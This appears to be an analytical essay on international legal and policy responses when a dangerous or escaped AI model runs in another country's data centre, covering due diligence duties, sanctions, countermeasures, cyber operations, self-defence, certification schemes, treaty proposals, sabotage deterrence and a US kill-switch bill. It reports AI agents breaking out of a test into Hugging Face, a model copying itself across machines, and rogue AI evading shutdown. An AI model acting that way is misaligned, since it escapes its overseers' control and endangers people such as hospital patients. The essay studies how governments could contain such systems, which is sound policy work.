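The injured government's possible responses range from cutting off trade to bombing the building where the system runs. Some are lawful against any country, others only against one that has broken international law. The lawful options therefore depend partly on whether international law requires a state to act when it learns of a dangerous AI system on its territory.

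### The duty to prevent harm to other states

The oldest authority on this question is a 1941 arbitration ruling on air pollution. A smelter at Trail in British Columbia released sulphur dioxide that drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. The tribunal ruled that no state may allow its territory to be used in this way if the injury to another state is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. It held Canada responsible even though a private company owned the smelter.

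The International Court of Justice stated the duty more generally in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, holding that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and more than 40 sailors had died. The court never established who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and did not warn the ships.

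Lawyers call this a due diligence duty, meaning that a state must take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other states from its territory. The steps don't have to succeed. A host would breach the duty if it filed the letter away without acting, but it would comply if it sent police promptly, even if the thieves had already moved the weights.

The host must know about the harm. In *Corfu Channel* the court refused to assume that a government knows everything that happens on its territory, but it accepted circumstantial evidence because a victim cannot search another country for direct proof. The letter in the hospital case would give the host this knowledge if its evidence were convincing, but convincing evidence may be hard to provide. To show that the model is the stolen one, somebody has to compare it with the original, and the developer is unlikely to send its weights to a government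 it suspects of sheltering the thieves. The injured government may also want to hide how its spies found the data centre.

RAND, an American research organisation, ran four sessions of an exercise in which participants played senior US officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), officials need to establish who or what is behind such an attack before they can shape an international response.

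A host can be held responsible for inaction only if it was also able to act. In 1980 the International Court of Justice ruled against Iran over the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, because the authorities knew their obligations, had the means to meet them and did nothing. A government that controls the town with the data centre is in much the same position, because cutting off a building's electricity takes no expertise in AI, but a government that has lost the town to a militia has a stronger defence.

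Finally, the harm must be serious. Attacks on hospitals would qualify. An agent that sells translations and pays for its servers does not violate any other state's rights, so the host could leave it alone even if every neighbouring country had banned such agents. A stolen model that the thieves use only for their own office work is a harder case. The developer has lost a valuable secret, but the theft may have happened in another country, and it is unclear whether the host must stop the thieves from using the model.

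### Whether the duty applies to computers

In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts with computers. France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands hold that states also have a legal duty of due diligence in cyberspace. Britain, Israel and the United States have said they do not see enough state practice to support a binding rule.

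Supporters of a binding rule argue that a state's duty to stop its territory from being used to harm other states was never limited to fumes or sea mines, so it covers servers too. But customary international law comes from what states do because they believe the law requires it, and states rarely accuse each other of breaking this duty online. Self-interest probably also makes the United States reluctant to accept a binding rule, since criminals rent or hijack a great many American servers and it could face complaints from all over the world.

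Even the stricter view, that due diligence is binding, requires fairly little of a host. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, takes this view. But most of the experts who wrote it, convened by a NATO-accredited centre, rejected a duty to monitor networks for harm in advance. On their view, a permissive country could leave its data centres uninspected and would have to act only once it learned of a particular case.

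### Requests, offers of help and sanctions

The injured government would normally start by asking the host to act, perhaps under one of the cybercrime treaties, and offering technical help. If the host consents, foreign specialists may enter the data centre or disable the model remotely without violating the host's sovereignty.

A host can also consent in advance. In 2004 Liberia signed an agreement that lets the United States ask to board Liberian ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction or related materials. If Liberia does not respond within two hours of acknowledging the request, the United States may treat the silence as permission. Panama and the Marshall Islands signed similar agreements that year. A comparable treaty on data centres would have settled the hospital case on the first day. The three ship registries were not eager to police their ships, but signed because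 they depended on American goodwill. Their example weakens the objection that the countries most willing to sign would be those that already respond to requests.

If the host ignores the request, other governments may take unfriendly but lawful steps, which lawyers call retorsion. They can expel diplomats, end aid, stop selling chips or forbid their own companies to deal with the data centre. They do not need to prove that the host broke any law. Masahiro Kurosaki, a professor of international law, points out in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) that sanctions impose penalties after the damage is done instead of protecting the asset. Allies can impose sanctions in parallel, each under its own law, but this does not amount to a joint finding that the host acted illegally, which they would need for a stronger collective response.

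The UN Security Council could make sanctions binding on every country if it found a threat to international peace. In 2004 it passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups, and it could pass a similar resolution on stolen AI models. But any of the five permanent members could veto such a resolution, and two of them, the United States and China, have most of the world's AI chips.

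### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is a normally illegal act that an injured state takes to make a wrongdoer stop. For example, the injured state might suspend landing rights that an aviation treaty guarantees to the host's airline. The measure must be proportionate to the injury, must not involve military force and should be as reversible as possible. The injured state must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, though it may act sooner if its rights need urgent protection.

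A state may take countermeasures only in response to an earlier breach of international law. If due diligence is a binding duty, a host that stays silent for a month about attacks on hospitals has breached it, and the injured state may suspend the host's landing rights. If due diligence is only a voluntary norm, the host has done nothing illegal, and the injured state would break a treaty by suspending those rights. The United States and Britain would be among the countries most able to act against a haven, but they have argued against making due diligence binding, the rule that would most clearly entitle them to act.

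Kurosaki shows that even theft of the weights by the host's own intelligence service might not count as a wrong. Many Western governments accept that one state's cyber operation can violate another's sovereignty, but only if it does physical damage, stops something from working or interferes with the functions of government. Copying a file does none of these. The developer still has the model, and its computers work as before. The developer's country might therefore have no right to take countermeasures over the theft, however valuable the model was.

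The law is also unclear on who may take countermeasures. Estonia has argued since 2019 that uninjured countries may take them in support of an injured one, while France took the opposite view that year. If France is right, a stronger ally could not lawfully suspend a treaty with the host on behalf of a small country whose hospitals were under attack.

### Entering the data centre remotely

The injured government might prefer to break into the servers and delete the model. Governments fall into roughly three groups on whether this is legal:

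- France and the 55 members of the African Union hold that any unauthorised access by one state to computers in another violates sovereignty, whatever the effects.
- Japan and most Western governments require damage, loss of function or interference with government.
- Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace at all, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position.

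States in the first group would consider it unlawful for a foreign agency even to look inside the servers to check that it had found the right model. The second group would probably permit this, but might not permit shutting the servers down. Deleting one set of weights while leaving the machines working would be a borderline case, because the *Tallinn Manual* reports no agreement on how much loss of function makes an operation unlawful. Britain would consider the operation unlawful only if it broke a more specific rule, such as the ban on coercing another state in its own affairs.

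The American lawyers Goldsmith and Loomis give the best-developed defence of the British and American positions in *"Defend Forward" and Sovereignty*. They argue that the *Tallinn Manual* derives detailed prohibitions from a very general principle, with little legal authority and almost no attention to what states do. States constantly spy on each other, for example, and crossing a border to do so does not always break international law. Goldsmith and Loomis wrote in support of "defend forward", an American strategy of disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source. In the one publicly acknowledged operation they describe, the United States cut off a Russian organisation's internet access to stop it from interfering in the 2018 congressional elections.

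Kurosaki answers the argument from state practice with a point the International Court of Justice made in 1986. States weaken a rule when they break it and claim a right to do so, but not when they break it and deny having done so. Governments usually deny their hacking. This reply works well for denied operations such as Russia's and China's, but not for a strategy that the United States has announced and called lawful.

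Goldsmith and Loomis also distinguish sabotage from law enforcement. They argue that the ban on enforcing one's own laws abroad covers arrests, police actions and orders to produce evidence, but not operations with another purpose. If they are right, the FBI would break international law by deleting the stolen model under an American search warrant, but the military could delete the same file in the same way to protect American hospitals. A host government might see little difference between the two operations.

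*Corfu Channel* gives some reason for caution. Three weeks after the explosions, Britain swept the strait for mines without Albania's permission, partly to secure evidence for its case. The court held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, even though it also held Albania responsible for the explosions.

A government that cannot show an earlier wrong might plead necessity. This defence excuses an otherwise illegal act if the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and if it does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. The standard example is the *Torrey Canyon* oil spill of 1967. After other attempts to deal with the spill failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil, and no country protested. But the wreck lay outside any state's territorial waters, the crew had left, and the ship was of no further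 use to anyone. Kurosaki calls the defence narrow and contested. It would suit action against a model about to cause a disaster much better than action against one that might cause harm someday.

### Force against an unwilling or unable host

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, except in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises it. The self-defence exception clearly covers attacks by another state, and some governments extend it to attacks by private groups. On their view, the victim state may strike the group in another country if that country's government is unwilling or unable to stop the attacks. The United States gave this justification in 2014 when it bombed the Islamic State group in Syria without the Syrian government's consent.

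Supporters argue that a country should not have to put up with attacks because the attackers have found a weak or hostile host. Opponents, including Mexico and Brazil, reply that the Charter contains no such exception and that the doctrine lets the state using force judge whether the host has done enough. The International Court of Justice has not accepted the doctrine and has generally read the right of self-defence narrowly. In practice, only countries with strong armed forces can use the doctrine, and they mostly use it in militarily weaker ones.

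Even a government that accepts the "unwilling or unable" doctrine could use force only in response to an armed attack, which the International Court of Justice identifies by its scale and effects. If an escaped model shut down hospital equipment and killed a large number of patients, many governments would probably call that an armed attack, but few would if it copied medical records. The doctrine also assumes that the attacker is an organised group of people. Thieves running a stolen model might be such a group, but nobody has settled whether an AI agent without human partners could be one.

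An air strike would also be a poor way to get rid of software. It would destroy 40 servers and every other customer's property, and it might kill the staff. Any backup kept elsewhere would survive, and the host government would have a grievance and some reason to help the thieves.

### Why the law of piracy does not help

Under article 105 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, any state may seize a pirate ship on the high seas, arrest the people on board and try them in its own courts. No similar rule exists for AI systems. Such a rule would let any government shut down an escaped system wherever it found one, without having to argue about the host's duties.

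Any country may seize pirates on the high seas because those waters belong to nobody, but that right ends where a country's territorial waters begin. When pirates based in Somalia were attacking ships in 2008, the Security Council had to authorise countries cooperating with Somalia's transitional government to pursue them into Somali waters, and that government consented. A data centre is on some country's land, so a treaty that copied the piracy rule word for word would not cover it.

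Governments could agree on a treaty that requires every member to prosecute or extradite people who release an AI agent or run stolen weights, as treaties on aircraft hijacking do for hijackers. Offenders would then have fewer countries to hide in. The treaty would do nothing about a model whose makers had vanished, and it would bind only the countries that joined.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a plan that avoids these disputes because it operates through trade. An International AI Organization would check whether a country regulates AI to an agreed standard, and would certify countries rather than individual companies or AI projects. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. As with port inspection, a government could stay outside the system, but businesses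 on its territory would lose access to members' markets.

Certifying countries has an advantage over certifying companies, because a hosting company that loses its certificate can reopen under another name, as several bulletproof hosts have done, and a government cannot. The plan also gives honest exporters in the host country a reason to complain to their own government about the data centre. In the hospital case, the organisation could warn the host country that it would lose its certificate in 60 days, and the country's car makers would presumably complain to their government immediately.

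The loss could easily exceed what a haven earns. At the rent assumed earlier, a thousand copies of a model would bring in about $210 million a year before the cost of chips and power, which is a lot for a hosting company but very little compared with a manufacturing country's exports. A country that mostly sells oil or copper would have less to fear, because producing them takes little AI.

Customs officers would struggle to apply the ban because they couldn't tell by inspecting a washing machine whether an uncertified country's AI had written part of its software or checked the factory's accounts. The rule would probably have to rely on declarations from manufacturers, or cover only a few products where the AI matters most. If an escaped model sold its work online, that work would not pass through customs.

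*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that an International AI Agency certify each country's regulation and that a separate Secure Chips Agreement bar uncertified countries from importing advanced AI chips. This penalty is easier to enforce because officials can count chips and only a few companies make them. Access to chips is also the main reason for countries to join. But like any threat to withhold chips, the ban would leave the 40 servers running.

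Both plans would judge how a country regulates AI in general, rather than whether it shelters an escaped system. A well-regulated country might keep its certificate despite failing to notice a stolen model for a year, while one with no AI law might shut a stolen model down within an hour of hearing about it. To deal with havens, the standard would need to specifically test how quickly a country responds to requests to switch off a system.

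### A ban on training, enforced against everyone

Some researchers want much stricter international rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty with comments on each part. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training AI models with more than a set amount of computation. Members would move their AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that could undermine the limit. Details such as inspection procedures would be settled later, as they were for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country negotiates its own arrangements with inspectors.

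The draft would extend monitoring to quite small installations, covering any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The eight-chip server described earlier is over that limit, so it would have to go into a monitored building. A hidden server would then be illegal in every member state, no matter whose model was on it, so investigators would not need to prove that the weights were stolen.

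The draft agreement starts with export controls and sanctions against countries that stay outside it. As a last resort, it would let members sabotage or destroy a project that was heading towards superintelligence, whether or not the host country had joined. A treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that never agreed to it, so members that bombed a non-member's data centre would still need a justification under the UN Charter. The draft relies on a broad reading of self-defence that many governments would reject.

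Barnett, who describes a regime based on this draft, thinks members could manage a small number of uncooperative states through diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force. However, tracking could become infeasible if those states had acquired enough untracked chips. Barnett also worries that leaders might be unwilling to carry out a threat of force, so it would not deter anyone. He adds that leaders frightened enough to restrain AI in their own countries would probably be frightened enough to enforce the rules abroad.

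Much of the technology for such a treaty is not ready. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate the tools that different plans for halting AI would need. Chips that report their own location, monitoring built into hardware, and models that run only on particular hardware all get the lowest rating, which means that they lack working prototypes or that important details remain undefined. Such models would be especially useful against theft, because a thief who copied the weights could not run them on ordinary chips.

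The agreement would do more to prevent future escapes than to end one already under way. It allows people to keep running existing models, on the assumption that these are not catastrophically dangerous. An escaped copy of such a model would break the hardware rules if it ran on an unmonitored cluster, but the agreement's strongest powers were not written for that kind of danger.

### Deterrence by sabotage

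In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that great powers will police each other without a treaty. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligent AI, its rivals would be in danger whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so they would sabotage the project. Each country would hold back because it expected sabotage.

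Sabotage could begin with spying and continue with covert interference, such as bribing an employee to tamper with the training data. Open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply would come next, followed by physical attacks on the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They argue that the largest data centres are easy to find and impractical to protect, because building one underground takes three to five times as long and spies or hackers could still get in.

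"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence in which states sabotage a rival's AI project if they consider it a threat. The paper calls this the default situation, but says governments would need to maintain it. It recommends that countries tell each other what would provoke an attack, build large data centres away from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody attacks data centres that only run ordinary chatbots.

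Critics of MAIM object that a rival's progress in AI is much harder to observe than a missile launch. A government might attack too early because of a rumour, or too late because the decisive advance was a better algorithm, which satellites cannot detect. Sabotage may also only delay a project, whereas a nuclear exchange would devastate both sides. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that misunderstandings are a danger and propose inspections to reduce it, but a country that thought it was about to win would have little reason to let inspectors in.

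Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) fits a small haven badly. It is supposed to be stable because each side can damage the other, but a country with 40 servers and no cyber force cannot threaten the United States with similar damage, so only the haven would be under threat. The attackers would also be too late to sabotage the training, because the thieves would already have a finished model. And the weaknesses of an enormous data centre do not apply to a rack of servers that the thieves can move in a van.

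For terrorists and small hostile states, Hendrycks and colleagues instead recommend preventing access to chips and weights. They concede that deterrence loses much of its value if such groups acquire large numbers of chips.

### Off switches at home

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, American politicians proposed a domestic law. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to stop their most powerful models and cut off individual users, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a model, and the company would have to obey while it appealed. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

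The bill's definition of losing control includes a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. But the order would go to the company that offers the model to customers, and that company can switch off only the machines it controls. If the weights were already on 40 servers abroad, the company could obey the order and cut off its paying customers, but the thieves would still have the model and the attacks on hospitals would continue.

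The bill would not cover the thieves' hosting company, because it applies only to businesses that earned at least $500 million from the model in the previous year, and only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. It lets the department investigate abroad where other law allows, but not shut anything down there. It would help with a stolen copy by requiring a company under an emergency order to preserve the weights, which investigators could then compare with a suspect model.

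The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes unreleased models and incidents during structured testing, and the July break-in began in a test of an unreleased model. Lawyers could dispute whether the testing exclusion applies, because the bill describes one kind of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. The exclusion for unreleased models looks harder to dispute.

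In late November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu hoped to pass it by the end of the year. The Senate had blocked a similar bill in September. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports an objection from Bill Gates, who wants compulsory monitoring instead. Gates said AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers" and become impossible to shut down. This is only partly reassuring, because a model has already copied itself across vulnerable machines in a test.

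### Last resorts

If an escaped model had spread around the world and threatened human survival, governments might consider measures that ignored borders altogether. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, examines three that the United States could conceivably attempt alone and at short notice:

- Nuclear explosions in space could produce electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Nobody can predict how much computing equipment would survive. The damage to power grids and other essential systems would be enormous, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.
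- The government could try to shut down the global internet. The internet has so many alternative routes that some of it would probably keep working, and a capable AI might manage without the services that people rely on. A shutdown would also leave every existing copy where it was, while people lost the means to coordinate a response.
- Other software could hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer considers this relatively more promising but highly speculative. A program free enough to win might itself escape control, although it would have whole data centres at its disposal while its opponent had to steal machines.

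Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable or effective, even if governments accept terrible damage. The paper therefore emphasizes preventing such a crisis and planning with other countries before one begins. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre. With a cooperative host, that would be the first thing to try, and it would do almost no damage.

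### Powerful hosts and suspicious neighbours

Most of these measures would work far better against a weak host than a strong one. If the 40 servers were in the United States or China, a small country whose hospitals were under attack could do little. Its sanctions would have little effect, and it depends on one or both of them for chips. It could sue at the International Court of Justice only if the host had accepted the court's jurisdiction, and winning might not help. When the court ruled for Nicaragua against the United States in 1986, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. The strongest countries have also largely stayed off financial blacklists, and a certification body would likewise struggle to withhold a certificate from a country that makes everyone else's chips.

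Smaller states have good reason to fear the stronger measures. Kurosaki notes that the African Union's members take a strict view of sovereignty online because they have overwhelmingly been targets of cyber operations. These states would probably see a right to enter uncooperative data centres as a right for the United States, China and a few others to enter theirs. If the United States could delete a model in Ghana because it judged the model to be out of control, Russia could claim the right to do the same in Estonia, based on its own judgement.

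Rogue AI agents have not been central to debates about national control of AI, because many governments see them as remote or less urgent than access to the technology. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford University and the Carnegie Endowment based on research and a workshop, finds that countries seeking control over their own AI are mainly concerned about dependence on foreign companies, exploitation and unequal power. When the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, the main reaction abroad was alarm that Washington could cut countries off, though the episode also drew attention to what such models could do.

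This makes it harder to win support for cooperation against havens, but it also suggests what other countries might want in return. The memo discusses a bargain in which the United States would guarantee access to its best AI in exchange for commitments on safety and security. One of those commitments could be a promise to shut down escaped systems on request, and most governments would give up very little by making it. Such a bargain would probably not be easy to reach, according to the memo, because many countries do not trust American guarantees and those with nothing the United States wants would have little bargaining power.

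The workshop took place on June 17, 2026, about three weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the memo, governments may care more about shared risks if widely available models begin to cause serious harm across borders.
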